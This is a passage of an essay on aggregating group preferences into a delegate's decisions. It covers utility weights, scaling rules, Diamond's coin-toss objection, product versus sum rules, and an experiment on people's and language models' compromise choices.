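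A group's past choices may also reveal how it weighs its members against each other. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) discuss work by Börgers and Choo that takes this approach. It uses pairs of lotteries over which two members have opposite preferences, while the other members and the group as a whole are indifferent. Suppose the community's old council was indifferent to giving up two units of knowledge for one of nature. Its rate was then 2, so it must have given Ana 3.5 times Ben's weight. A delegate that takes over from the council could keep these weights, but they only describe what the council did, and Ben may think it treated him badly.

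### Agreeing on the weights

The members can also agree on the weights, perhaps in a constitution that ties each member's weight to votes, shares or financial contributions. Nobody then has to judge whether nature matters more to Ana than knowledge does to Ben. The agreement's authority comes from the members' consent, so it depends on the conditions under which they consented. If Ana could leave the community more easily than Ben, she could probably insist on a larger weight.

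An agreement on weights alone is incomplete, because the group's trade-offs also depend on how each member's utility is scaled. Suppose Ana pays three quarters of the community's costs, and the members agree on a weight of 3 for her and 1 for Ben. If the delegate writes Ana's utility as 4N + K and Ben's as N + 4K, the group's rate is 13/7, or about 1.86. If it writes Ana's as 40N + 10K, which represents the same preferences, the rate is 121/34, or about 3.56. Equal weights, as in "one member, one vote", have the same problem. The constitution must therefore specify the utility scales or a reference bundle, or else state the group's exchange rate directly, which the members would have to renegotiate whenever their preferences changed.

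Economists' best-known rule for finding a fair bargain, proposed by John Nash, picks the outcome with the largest product of the members' gains over having no deal. Peitler and Schlag show that neither this rule nor its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, can come from a group ranking that satisfies the four axioms. A delegate that applied either rule separately to each set of offers would therefore violate the theorem's premises, as did the group that multiplied its members' utilities. The members could still use such a rule once to set the weights, which the delegate would then apply to every later deal.

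### Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom

If the members can't agree, the delegate might look for further axioms that determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add just one to Harsanyi's. If two members have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a preference by the difference between the two lotteries' utilities, after scaling each member's utility so that the member's worst possible outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

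Ana's and Ben's answers about gambles already gave such a scale, running from nothing to ten units of each value. Ana prefers ten units of nature to ten of knowledge by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and Ben prefers the knowledge by the same amount, so the group must be indifferent between the two. In a weighted sum, 0.6 times Ana's weight must then equal 0.6 times Ben's, so their weights are equal.

The general proof works the same way. If the members satisfy strong Pareto with the group and have independent prospects, then for any two members there are two lotteries over which they have equal and opposite preferences like these. The group must therefore maximise the plain sum of the scaled utilities, which is called relative utilitarianism. Mongin had claimed that equal weights need a condition linking different sets of preferences. Karni and Weymark reply that a single set is enough if we add information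 about the strength of preferences.

Karni and Weymark measure the strength of members' preferences by counting the gap between each member's best and worst outcomes as 1. The members' preferences don't require this measure. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't, and Karni and Weymark adopt it as a normative judgement. They offer several arguments for it, such as its naturalness and simplicity, but call them all contentious. Suppose Ana has devoted her life to forests and archives, while Ben has only a mild interest in either. The gap still counts as 1 for both. The measure therefore replaces many separate interpersonal comparisons with one general comparison, which some members may have good reason to reject.

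Scaling does have the practical advantage that, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out, a member can't overshadow the others by reporting extremely high utilities. Ana gains nothing by multiplying all her numbers by ten, but she can still gain by lying about how they compare. If the options are one unit of nature, one of knowledge, and nothing, nature and knowledge tie at 1.25 each when everyone reports honestly. If Ana claims not to value knowledge at all, knowledge's total drops to 1 and nature wins.

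### Five conditions that conflict

The best and worst outcomes define the scale, so the delegate has to decide which outcomes to include. It could use only the menu, meaning the options currently on offer, or everything that might ever be on offer. Peitler and Schlag arrive at both answers by starting from five conditions:

- The group's ranking of lotteries over the menu satisfies the four axioms.
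- It satisfies strong Pareto.
- It satisfies anonymity, so it stays the same if the members swap preferences.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the members' preferences about options outside the menu don't affect it.
- It satisfies menu independence, so removing an option doesn't change how the group ranks the rest.

Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy all five conditions. Suppose a group has two members, Ana and Ben, and the menu offers only a choice between one unit of nature and one of knowledge. The delegate may consider only that Ana prefers nature and Ben prefers knowledge, and Peitler and Schlag show that it must then be indifferent. It must also be indifferent if the choice is between two units of nature and one of knowledge, since Ana and Ben disagree in the same way. By menu independence, both results still hold when all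 three options are on the menu. By transitivity, the delegate is then indifferent between one unit of nature and two. But both members prefer two, so this violates strong Pareto.

Peitler and Schlag avoid this problem by relaxing either of the last two conditions. They call an option comparable to a set of others if, for each member, some lottery over those others is exactly as good as the option. If menu independence applies only when we remove comparable options, the group must maximise the sum of its members' utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1 over the menu. If we instead keep full menu independence and let the delegate ignore preferences about outside options only when these are comparable, the group must maximise the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over all possible options. Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for a group of n members.

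A case that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows how much the choice of scale matters. A planner must choose between two options for five children in a kindergarten. Under the first, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these two options define the scale, the first wins by 4 to 1, because an extra toy counts as much for each of the four as survival does for the fifth. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy counts for very little and the second option wins. Peitler and Schlag use the case to argue for considering options outside the menu, but it also counts heavily against their own rule of scaling by the menu.

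### An offer nobody wants

Scaling by the menu also lets outsiders manipulate the delegate. Suppose a counterparty offers the community one unit of nature, one unit of knowledge, or nothing, and then adds the option of losing three units of knowledge, which Ana and Ben both rank last.

| Option | Ana, before | Ben, before | Total, before | Ana, after | Ben, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
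| One unit of nature | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| One unit of knowledge | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.57 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Lose three units of knowledge | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group is at first indifferent between nature and knowledge, but it prefers nature once the extra offer is added. The extra offer would leave Ben 12 points worse off and Ana only 3, so it stretches his scale much more than hers. His preference for knowledge over nature shrinks from 0.75 to 0.19, while her opposite preference shrinks only from 0.75 to 0.43. The relaxed form of menu independence allows this change because the extra offer is worse than every other option, so no lottery over the others is equally bad.

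The group was willing to give up 1 unit of knowledge for a unit of nature and is now willing to give up about 1.61. Someone trading nature for knowledge could therefore get a better rate by adding an offer that nobody wants. Adding offers that would lose the group even more knowledge would push the rate towards 2.125. Adding offers that would lose it nature would push the rate down towards 0.47, which would benefit someone trading knowledge for nature.

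Arrow noticed in 1951 that options like this could affect scaled utilities. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) avoids the problem by scaling over the Pareto frontier, which leaves out any option that is worse for someone and better for nobody than some alternative. For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling by the menu, but including only options that no member ranks below having no deal. Either restriction excludes the loss of three units of knowledge.

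But a cleverer counterparty can get around both. Suppose it adds an offer of 2 units of knowledge for half a unit of nature to the original three options. Ana neither gains nor loses from this trade and Ben gains 7.5, so nobody ranks it below having no deal. It also lies on the Pareto frontier, because it is Ben's favourite. On Peitler and Schlag's scale, the totals are now 1.13 for the unit of nature, 1 for the trade and 0.78 for the unit of knowledge. The delegate chooses nature, although it was indifferent between nature and knowledge before the new offer. Scaling over the frontier also breaks the tie in favour of nature. Karni and Weymark similarly warn that, under their own rule, adding an option that becomes one member's favourite can reverse the group's ranking of two others.

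The delegate can prevent this by fixing a list of possible outcomes in advance and scaling over the whole list. Peitler and Schlag recommend this for policymakers, who often face one decision after another and need to be consistent. They apply it to a firm that could charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price gives consumers more total surplus, $82,500 against $71,250. But when they scale each group's surplus by what it would be if the good were sold at cost, the single price lowers the students' utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the separate prices therefore score higher.

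Someone still has to draw up the list of possible outcomes, and the weights depend on it. If the list runs from nothing to ten units of each value, Ana and Ben have equal weights on their original utilities and the group's rate is 1. If the community might instead get up to forty units of knowledge, Ana's best outcome is worth 80 points to her and Ben's is worth 170 to him. Her weight then rises to 17/8 of his, and the group's rate rises to about 1.55. Peitler and Schlag admit that a planner who can tailor the context to each application can justify almost any choice. The safest course for the delegate is probably to have the members agree on the list before any offers arrive, so this method needs an agreement too.

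### Members who are unsure of their own rates

Some members may not know their own exchange rates, or the delegate may have asked them too few questions to find out. Suppose Ana's utility could be 4N + K, 3N + 2K or anything in between, so her rate is between 1.5 and 4. Ben's could be anything from N + 4K to 2N + 3K, so his rate is between 1/4 and 2/3. Each of them finds one lottery at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under all their possible utility functions. If an outsider offers one unit of nature for 2 units of knowledge, Ana can't say whether she wants the trade.

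Danan and colleagues prove that the group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums, provided that a mild technical condition holds and the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. Each sum combines one of Ana's possible utility functions with one of Ben's. If the delegate uses equal weights and considers every combination, the sums range from 4N + 6K to 6N + 4K, and the group's rate ranges from 2/3 to 3/2. The delegate will give up less than 2/3 of a unit of knowledge for a unit of nature, won't give up more than 3/2, and can't decide about amounts in between.

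The undecided delegate can still accept both the forest deal and the telescope deal, because neither is a net loss at any rate from 2/3 to 3/2.

Doubt about the weights can have the same effect. If Ana and Ben are certain of their original utilities but the delegate knows only that Ana's weight is between half of Ben's and twice his, the group's rate again ranges from 2/3 to 3/2. We can't tell from such a range whether the members are unsure of their values or the delegate is unsure of the weights. Danan and colleagues find that, in general, the weights are even less determinate than in Harsanyi's theorem. Sometimes the possible weights depend on which utilities they are combined with, so we can't describe the group by listing the two separately. In one of their examples, the first member's weight is 3/4 with one of the second member's utility functions and 1/4 with another.

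The group can also be more decisive than its members. Suppose Ana and Ben are each unsure whether their own utility is 4N + K or N + 4K. The conditions of Danan and colleagues let the delegate adopt 4N + K and ignore the other possibility. The delegate will then give up three units of knowledge for one of nature, although neither member finds this trade at least as good as no trade.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition, Pareto*, that rules this out. If no member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group must not do so either. They assume that every possible utility function of every member ranks some outcome above another, as all of Ana's and Ben's rank ten units of each value above nothing. They prove that Pareto* holds exactly when, for every combination of one utility function from each member, the group's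 set contains a weighted sum of those functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Danan and colleagues' condition limits which sums the group's set may include, while Pareto* requires the set to include at least one sum for every combination. If all the members have the same set of possible utilities, the two conditions together require the group to adopt that whole set.

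The two conditions together don't determine the weights when the members have different sets of possible utility functions. A delegate that adopts all of Ana's possible utility functions and none of Ben's satisfies both conditions, because each of Ana's functions is a weighted sum in which Ben's weight is zero.

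## Fair chances: Diamond's objection

Suppose Ana and Ben have settled their weights, and the delegate finds that two options have the same total. A weighted sum gives the delegate no reason to toss a coin instead of just picking one. The economist Peter Diamond thought the toss could be better. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's 1955 paper, gives the example of a benefit that can go to either of two people but that they can't share.

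Segal's *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections* gives a numerical version of Diamond's objection in which the benefit is a kidney. Each person has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and the group weights their utilities equally.

| Policy | First person's average | Second person's average | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to the first person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
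| Give the kidney to the second person | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The group is indifferent between the first two policies. By independence, it must also be indifferent between the mixtures formed by combining each of them, half and half, with the first policy. The first policy mixed with itself is unchanged, and the second mixed with the first is the coin toss. Tossing a coin is therefore no better than giving the kidney to the first person.

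This is defensible, since exactly one person gets a kidney either way. But if the group gives the kidney directly to the first person, the second never has a chance of getting it, despite having an equally good claim. Many people therefore think the coin is fairer.

Ana and Ben face the same issue if a donor offers the community either ten units of nature or ten units of knowledge, with no mixtures. Nature gives Ana a utility of 40 and Ben 10, while knowledge gives Ana 10 and Ben 40. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives each person an expected utility of 25. With equal weights, all three options total 50.

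Breaking the tie makes matters worse for whoever loses. If Ana's weight is 1.01 and Ben's is 1, nature scores 50.4, the toss 50.25 and knowledge 50.1. The delegate will choose nature every time the donor returns, so Ben will never get a turn. Even allowing mixtures wouldn't help him, because ten units of nature would still have the highest total. The essay *Total utilitarianism is fine* discusses the familiar complaint that when two people each value a good at a constant rate, the total is either highest when one of them gets everything or the same for every division.

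### What Diamond rejects

The two people in the example satisfy the four axioms, and each wants the highest possible chance of getting the kidney. The Pareto conditions don't determine which option the group should prefer, because the first person would rather have the kidney for certain than toss for it, and the second would rather toss. So a group that prefers the toss doesn't go against any unanimous preference. It violates only the premise that its own preferences satisfy independence.

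Mongin notes that Sen took up the criticism in 1970 and that Harsanyi replied in 1975. According to Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), Diamond and Sen both objected that independence makes only final states matter to a group, not how it chooses. The objection is awkward for egalitarians too. Mongin and Pivato point out that egalitarians have to decide how their doctrine applies to risk, and that equal chances can conflict with equal final outcomes. The next section discusses this conflict.

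Courts have also recognised the appeal of lotteries. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped evict passengers from an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal recall that Baldwin, the judge at his trial, thought a lottery should have decided who had to go. Baldwin argued that a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and that it guards against partiality and oppression. Only the first reason threatens independence. The second is compatible with Harsanyi's premises, because a delegate that tosses a coin to prevent bribery expects better outcomes from tossing, and a weighted sum can count those outcomes.

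### A higher standard of rationality

Harsanyi asked in the title of his 1975 paper whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", and he thought they did not. He argued that someone who acts for others should meet a higher standard of rationality than someone managing their own affairs, so the group has even less excuse than Ana or Ben for breaking the axioms. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the axioms "absolutely inescapable" criteria for policy decisions. He advised anyone who found the weighted sum too inegalitarian to give up the Pareto condition rather than these axioms, but warned that this would often put equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

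Sen replied that whether a group should add up utilities is a moral question that an appeal to consistency can't settle.

I think Sen has the stronger argument here if the issue is only about standards. A trustee should be more careful with other people's money than with their own, but a group that tosses a coin to decide who gets a kidney isn't being careless. Its reason is to give both people a chance, and calling for higher standards doesn't show that this is a bad reason. Giving up the Pareto condition wouldn't help Diamond either, because the people in his example aren't unanimous about anything relevant.

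A stronger case for independence would show that groups that violate it act foolishly. But a group can prefer the coin without giving up independence or any other axiom.

### Putting fairness into the outcomes

Broome suggested describing outcomes more fully. "The first person gets the kidney" leaves out whether the second person had a fair chance. If we include this, the coin toss no longer leads to the same outcomes as giving one person the kidney without a toss. Suppose losing a fair toss is 0.1 units of utility better for a person than being passed over. Total utility is then 1.1 whoever wins the toss, compared with 1 if there was no toss. The group therefore prefers the toss without violating independence.

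The theorem still holds on this approach, but fairness counts only if someone benefits from it. Suppose neither person's utility depends on how the group chose who gets the kidney. Both are then indifferent between "the first person gets it after a toss" and "the first person gets it without one", so by Pareto indifference the group must be too. Ana's and Ben's utilities, 4N + K and N + 4K, include only nature and knowledge. If they care about nothing else, the delegate can't add a bonus for fairness. If they also care about having a fair chance, the formulas are incomplete, and the delegate should ask them how much nature or knowledge they would give up for one.

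Another difficulty is technical. The theorem covers all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that is certain to produce "the first person gets the kidney after a fair toss". But if the result was certain, the toss wasn't fair. The proof also relies on mixing lotteries without changing the outcomes, and here mixing changes them. If we mix the coin toss half and half with giving the kidney to the first person, that person's chance rises to 75 percent, and it is no longer clear that anyone who loses has lost fairly.

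Redescribing outcomes can also permit too much. Someone who makes the choices that Allais described could say that getting nothing after passing up a certain $2,400 is worse than getting nothing when no certain payment was available, and so is a different outcome. If every such difference counts, no pattern of choices violates the independence axiom. A delegate that redescribes outcomes therefore needs a rule about which differences matter, and much of its moral judgment will depend on that rule.

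### Rules without independence

Other critics accept the original descriptions of the outcomes but drop the independence axiom for the group. The first step of the theorem's proof doesn't use this axiom, so the group's ranking still depends only on each member's expected utility. But the group no longer has to rank options by a weighted sum of those utilities.

Epstein and Segal keep strong Pareto, continuity and expected-utility preferences for the members, and replace independence for the group with two other conditions. Both apply when the group is indifferent between two lotteries:

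- Randomization preference: if some member strictly prefers the first lottery and another strictly prefers the second, the group prefers a coin toss between them to either one.
- Mixture symmetry: the group is indifferent between a mixture with a one-third chance of the first lottery and two-thirds of the second, and the reverse mixture. The same holds for any other pair of proportions.

Independence implies mixture symmetry but conflicts with randomization preference. Epstein and Segal prove that a group meets all their conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. The function may include these utilities, their squares, and products of two of them. It must rise with each member's utility, and if two different lists of the members' utilities have equal value, the midpoint between them must have a higher value.

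For two members with positive utilities, one family of these functions is

λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ (lambda) is at least 0 and less than 1. If λ were 1, this would be the square of u₁ + u₂ and would rank lotteries just as the plain sum does. With λ at 0, it is twice the product. The donor's offer to Ana and Ben shows the effect.

| Chance of nature | Ana's average | Ben's average | λ = 0 | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1 (the sum) |
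|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 800 | 1,650 | 2,500 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,850 | 2,500 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 1,875 | 2,500 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 30 | 1,200 | 1,850 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 800 | 1,650 | 2,500 |

The group prefers an even toss whenever λ is below 1, and λ determines how much it will sacrifice for equal averages. If the donor allows mixtures, the group doesn't need a coin, because five units of each value give both members 25 for certain.

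Mixture symmetry is the main condition that narrows the choice to quadratic functions. Epstein and Segal defend it by saying that a group would contradict itself if it judged two sides' claims to be equal and then preferred the mixture that favoured one side. But they reject a natural extension to three lotteries, in which the group would be indifferent to swapping the chances of any two. If two of the three were identical, this extension would make all mixtures equally good, and tossing a coin would have no value. Someone attracted to the first condition might reasonably wonder why the second must be rejected when it seems almost as plausible.

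All of these functions except the product also need interpersonal comparisons. For example, if λ is 1/2 and the delegate multiplies Ana's utility by ten, it will rank some lotteries differently.

### Multiplying average utilities

To apply the product rule to a lottery, a group averages each member's utility over the outcomes and then multiplies the averages. The rule that violated Pareto earlier instead averages the product over the outcomes. Rewriting Ana's utility as 40N + 10K makes every product ten times as large, so the ranking stays the same. A delegate using this rule therefore doesn't have to decide whether a point of Ana's utility matters as much as a point of Ben's.

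Scott Garrabrant defends the product in a series of essays on what he calls geometric rationality. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines that you have forgotten who you are and could be anybody. A utilitarian would maximise the average of everyone's expected utilities, and an egalitarian would maximise the lowest of them. Both need to put the utilities on a common scale, and either can go badly wrong depending on the scale. If the scale gives a Cookie Monster enormous utility from each cookie, he takes nearly all of the utilitarian's resources. If it prevents an Oscar the Grouch from ever rising much above zero, he takes nearly all of the egalitarian's.

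Garrabrant shows that the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree under some scaling of people's utilities, as long as lotteries are allowed and everyone can have a positive utility at once. To find this scaling, we take the lottery with the largest product of utilities and divide each person's utility by what they get from it, so that everyone has exactly 1. Near this point, a small change in the sum of the utilities is almost the same as the change in the sum of their logarithms, which is the logarithm of the product. If some other lottery had a higher sum, moving slightly towards it would therefore raise the product, which is already as large as possible. So the utilitarian, who maximizes the sum, can't do better. Neither can the egalitarian, who maximizes the lowest utility, because giving everyone more than 1 would also raise the sum.

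The coin toss gives the largest product for the donor's offer. If Ana's utility is 40N + 10K, her average is 250 and Ben's is 25, and dividing each person's average by that number gives 1. If we write Ana's utility as 4N + K instead, her average is 25, and dividing it by 25 gives the same answer.

The agreement holds only for the options that we used to set the scale, so adding an option can require a new scale. The argument also singles out the product only if the egalitarian insists on equal utilities as well as the highest possible minimum. In reply to a reader, Garrabrant gave an example with three people in which many other lotteries also achieve the highest possible minimum.

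This rule is a version of Nash's bargaining solution, so it depends on the starting point from which the delegate measures each member's gain. Suppose the delegate decides that, without a deal, Ana would be ten points worse off than it had thought. Nature then counts as a gain of 50 for her and knowledge as a gain of 20. The best lottery now gives nature only one chance in three, because at those odds both members gain an average of 30. Ana gets less because she has more to lose if the bargaining fails. Real bargains may work this way, but few people would call the result fair. Garrabrant suggests that the starting point should be a default that people are entitled to, so the moral question becomes what that default is. The rule can also give members unequal influence by weighting some people's logarithms more than others'.

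*Total utilitarianism is fine* objects that rules like this one make the group more averse to risk than its members are. It argues that if Charlie is about to become either Alice or Bob, and wouldn't be cautious as either of them, he has no reason to be cautious now. This is a fair criticism of averaging the product over the outcomes, but it doesn't apply to multiplying the averages. If Ana and Ben both prefer a gamble to a certain outcome, the gamble raises both of their averages and therefore the product. A group that multiplies the averages never refuses a gamble that everyone wants, and avoids only inequality in what its members can expect.

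The essay also argues, more convincingly, that most goods become less valuable to a person as they get more of them, so even a plain sum favours sharing. This answers the complaint for divisible goods, but it doesn't help the person who has no chance of getting the kidney.

The product also violates Epstein and Segal's mixture symmetry axiom once the group has a third member, because a product of three utilities isn't quadratic. For example, two lotteries with average utilities of (8, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8. A mixture with a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second scores about 10.7, while the reverse mixture scores about 10.2, but mixture symmetry requires the two scores to be equal. Someone who wants a fair coin toss therefore has to choose between rules that agree for two people but differ for larger groups.

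### After the coin has landed

Suppose the delegate tosses a coin for the donor's offer and nature wins. Ana's utility is 40 and Ben's is 10, so the product is 400. With another toss, the product of their expected utilities would be 625. If the first toss was better than choosing nature outright, a second toss seems better now, and the delegate may never stop tossing.

An outsider could exploit this by demanding one unit of knowledge for each new toss. After the delegate gives up one unit, Ana would average 24 and Ben 21, for a product of 504, still more than 400. If the delegate starts afresh after every toss, it will give up three units, whichever way the coin lands. By then Ana's average will have fallen to 22 and Ben's to 13, although each could have averaged 25 if the delegate had accepted the first result.

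Epstein and Segal reply that a delegate should take the first toss into account, because once Ana has won a fair toss, she and Ben no longer have equal claims. They propose that, after the toss, the group should prefer one option to another exactly when it would have preferred the whole plan containing that option beforehand. The delegate therefore still counts the result that would have followed if Ben had won, which had utilities of 10 for Ana and 40 for Ben, by adding these to their new utilities before multiplying. Keeping nature then scores (40 + 10) × (10 + 40) = 2,500, while a second toss scores only (25 + 10) × (25 + 40) = 2,275, even if holding it lowers no one's utility.

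The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 for letting forgone possibilities count in this way when an individual violates independence. Epstein and Segal think the case is much stronger for a group, because a group has to respect its own procedures to remain credible.

They also give an example in which starting afresh would harm everyone, even without a second coin toss. Two people are to share one unit of health, which can't be divided, and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7 on average and the product of their expected values is 49. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, and the product of these values is 24. A group that recalculated would give both units of money to the loser, because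 10 × 3 is 30. But if both people had known this in advance, each would have expected only 6.5, rather than the 7 they can expect from a group that remembers the toss and keeps to the original plan.

So giving up independence doesn't make a group exploitable, as long as it carries out its plans. But the delegate needs a record of what might have happened, because it can't judge a deal only by the options still open.

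Anyone who counts past chances towards fairness also has to decide how far back to look. Harsanyi argued that artificial lotteries are superfluous because accidents of birth and life history have already randomised everyone's circumstances, and he asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Hardly anyone thinks it would be fairer to redistribute people's genes at random. Sen pointed out that utilitarians cannot use this example, because they would be indifferent between redistributing the genes and leaving them alone. Epstein and Segal agree with Harsanyi that a second lottery would add nothing after the natural one. Under their rule, redistribution would make things worse, just as a second coin toss would.

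Their answer is less satisfying when nature's lottery has nothing to do with the benefit. Suppose one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in eye color, one green and the other blue. Viewed from before their birth, a rule that sends the person with green eyes also gives both an equal chance. Epstein and Segal's axioms require a lottery only if the group is now indifferent between drafting one and drafting the other, and they leave open whether it is. A delegate for Ana and Ben would have the same problem. Ben might say that he deserves a new toss, and Ana might say that the donor's choice of what to offer was already random enough.

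### An exchange rate that moves

The product also changes the answer to the question of how much knowledge the group should give up for nature. Write U_A and U_B for Ana's and Ben's average utilities over everything the delegate currently plans or expects. One more unit of nature raises Ana's average by 4 and Ben's by 1, so for small changes it raises the product at a rate of 4U_B + U_A. One more unit of knowledge raises it at a rate of U_B + 4U_A. The group's exchange rate is therefore

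R = (4U_B + U_A) / (U_B + 4U_A).

| Ana's average utility | Ben's average utility | Knowledge the group would give up for one unit of nature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.93 |

At any moment, the delegate makes small trades as if it were using a weighted sum in which each member's weight is 1 divided by their average utility. When Ana's average is 10 and Ben's is 5, his weight is twice hers, and the weights swap if their averages do. The member with the lower average has more influence, so the group's rate moves towards theirs.

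A delegate that satisfied all of the theorem's premises couldn't do this, because Ana's and Ben's own rates are constant, so its rate would have to be constant too. If the group's preferences don't have to satisfy independence, the delegate's rate can change, and it will still never go against a preference that Ana and Ben share, as long as both averages stay positive.

Suppose an outsider offers one unit of nature for one unit of knowledge. Ana gains 3 and Ben loses 3. If Ana is at 5 and Ben at 10, the trade moves them to 8 and 7, the product rises from 50 to 56, and the delegate accepts. If Ana is at 10 and Ben at 5, it moves them to 13 and 2, the product falls to 26, and the delegate refuses the same trade.

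This doesn't expose the delegate to the cycle in which Ana and Ben lost their art, as long as it judges every trade by its effect on the members' overall averages, because every trade it accepts then raises the same product. But it can't judge each deal separately, starting from zero. The forest deal alone would then leave Ben at −5 and the telescope deal alone would leave Ana at −5, and the delegate can't use a product with a negative factor as a guide. If it considers the two deals together, both members reach 5.

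The rate also depends on prospects unrelated to the trade. If another party's promise to protect a forest becomes more credible, Ana's average rises and the delegate will give up less for nature elsewhere. The coin toss over the donor's offer changes the rate only if the delegate ignores the losing result afterwards. Before the toss, both members average 25 and the rate is 1. If nature wins, a delegate that ignores the losing result puts Ana at 40 and Ben at 10, and its rate drops to about 0.47. A delegate that still counts the losing result keeps a rate of 1 for small trades.

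Whether a moving rate is a defect depends on what the community wants. It protects a member who is doing badly, which no fixed rate can do. But it also prevents the community from announcing the rate in advance and gives members a reason to argue about how well everyone is doing.

### What people choose as a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people favour sums or products. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a local health department choosing between three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to pick the best compromise. Depending on the version, the proposals reduced appointment waits, travel time or the cost of a visit, or added years of life.

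In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $1 | $51 | $51 | 103 | 2,601 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. Moore and colleagues looked for such cases by generating 19,657 scenarios in which every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of them. When the benefits could be anything from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed about 17 percent of the time.

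For the main test, the researchers used 18 scenarios where the rules disagreed and 11 where they agreed, each in four health settings. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw an area chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. The option with the largest sum covers the largest area in the area chart, and the option with the largest product is the box with the largest volume in the three-dimensional chart. In each of these four conditions, 102 participants gave a total of 216 answers to the scenarios where the rules disagreed.

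| What participants saw | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would give each option a third of the answers. Participants favored the product over the sum in every condition, even with the chart designed to display the sum. Without charts, they picked the best option in only 56 of 132 answers when both rules agreed on it, so many participants had probably found the bare numbers hard to follow.

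The study also compared the product with two other rules, one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum and one that maximises the smallest benefit. Participants preferred the product's choice whenever it differed from the other rules' choices, however large the penalty.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 chose the option with the largest product over the one with the largest sum even more often than people did. But when the same option had both the largest product and the largest sum, and the benefits were 1, 51 or 101, it did better than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Smaller models did worse. These models are now several generations old, so the results are no guide to how a current one would compromise.

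The human results are evidence that people dislike lopsided compromises, but they are weaker evidence for multiplying utilities. The experiment treated a dollar saved, or a day less waiting, as one unit of utility. If participants thought that the first $51 matters more to a group than the next $50, they could have added utilities and still chosen the equal proposal. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product of the benefits is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms.

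The ranking by product also depends on the starting point. If every group in the example saved another $100 under every proposal, the second proposal would have a larger product than the third (4,080,501 against 3,442,951). We don't know whether participants' views would also have changed.

The experiment did not test Diamond's objection either, because every proposal's outcome was certain and nobody could choose a coin toss. A group that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises could have made the same choices as the participants if each additional benefit raised its members' utilities by less.

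## When unanimous agreement about a gamble should bind the group

Diamond kept the Pareto condition and gave up independence for the group. Other critics keep independence but reject the full Pareto condition, which the theorem needs for both sure outcomes and gambles. They agree that a group should follow its members' unanimous preferences between sure outcomes, but doubt that it should always do so for gambles. Some object that a gamble everyone wants may be certain to leave someone badly off. Others point out that people may want the same gamble only because they disagree about the facts.

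### A gamble that is certain to hurt someone

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can produce only one of two medicines, and she would give it to both children. The equal medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight. The risky medicine leaves one child with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each child has an even chance of getting the better outcome.

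| Medicine | Adam and Bill, if Adam is lucky | Adam and Bill, if Bill is lucky | Each child's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | 1 and 0.65 | 0.65 and 1 | 0.825 |

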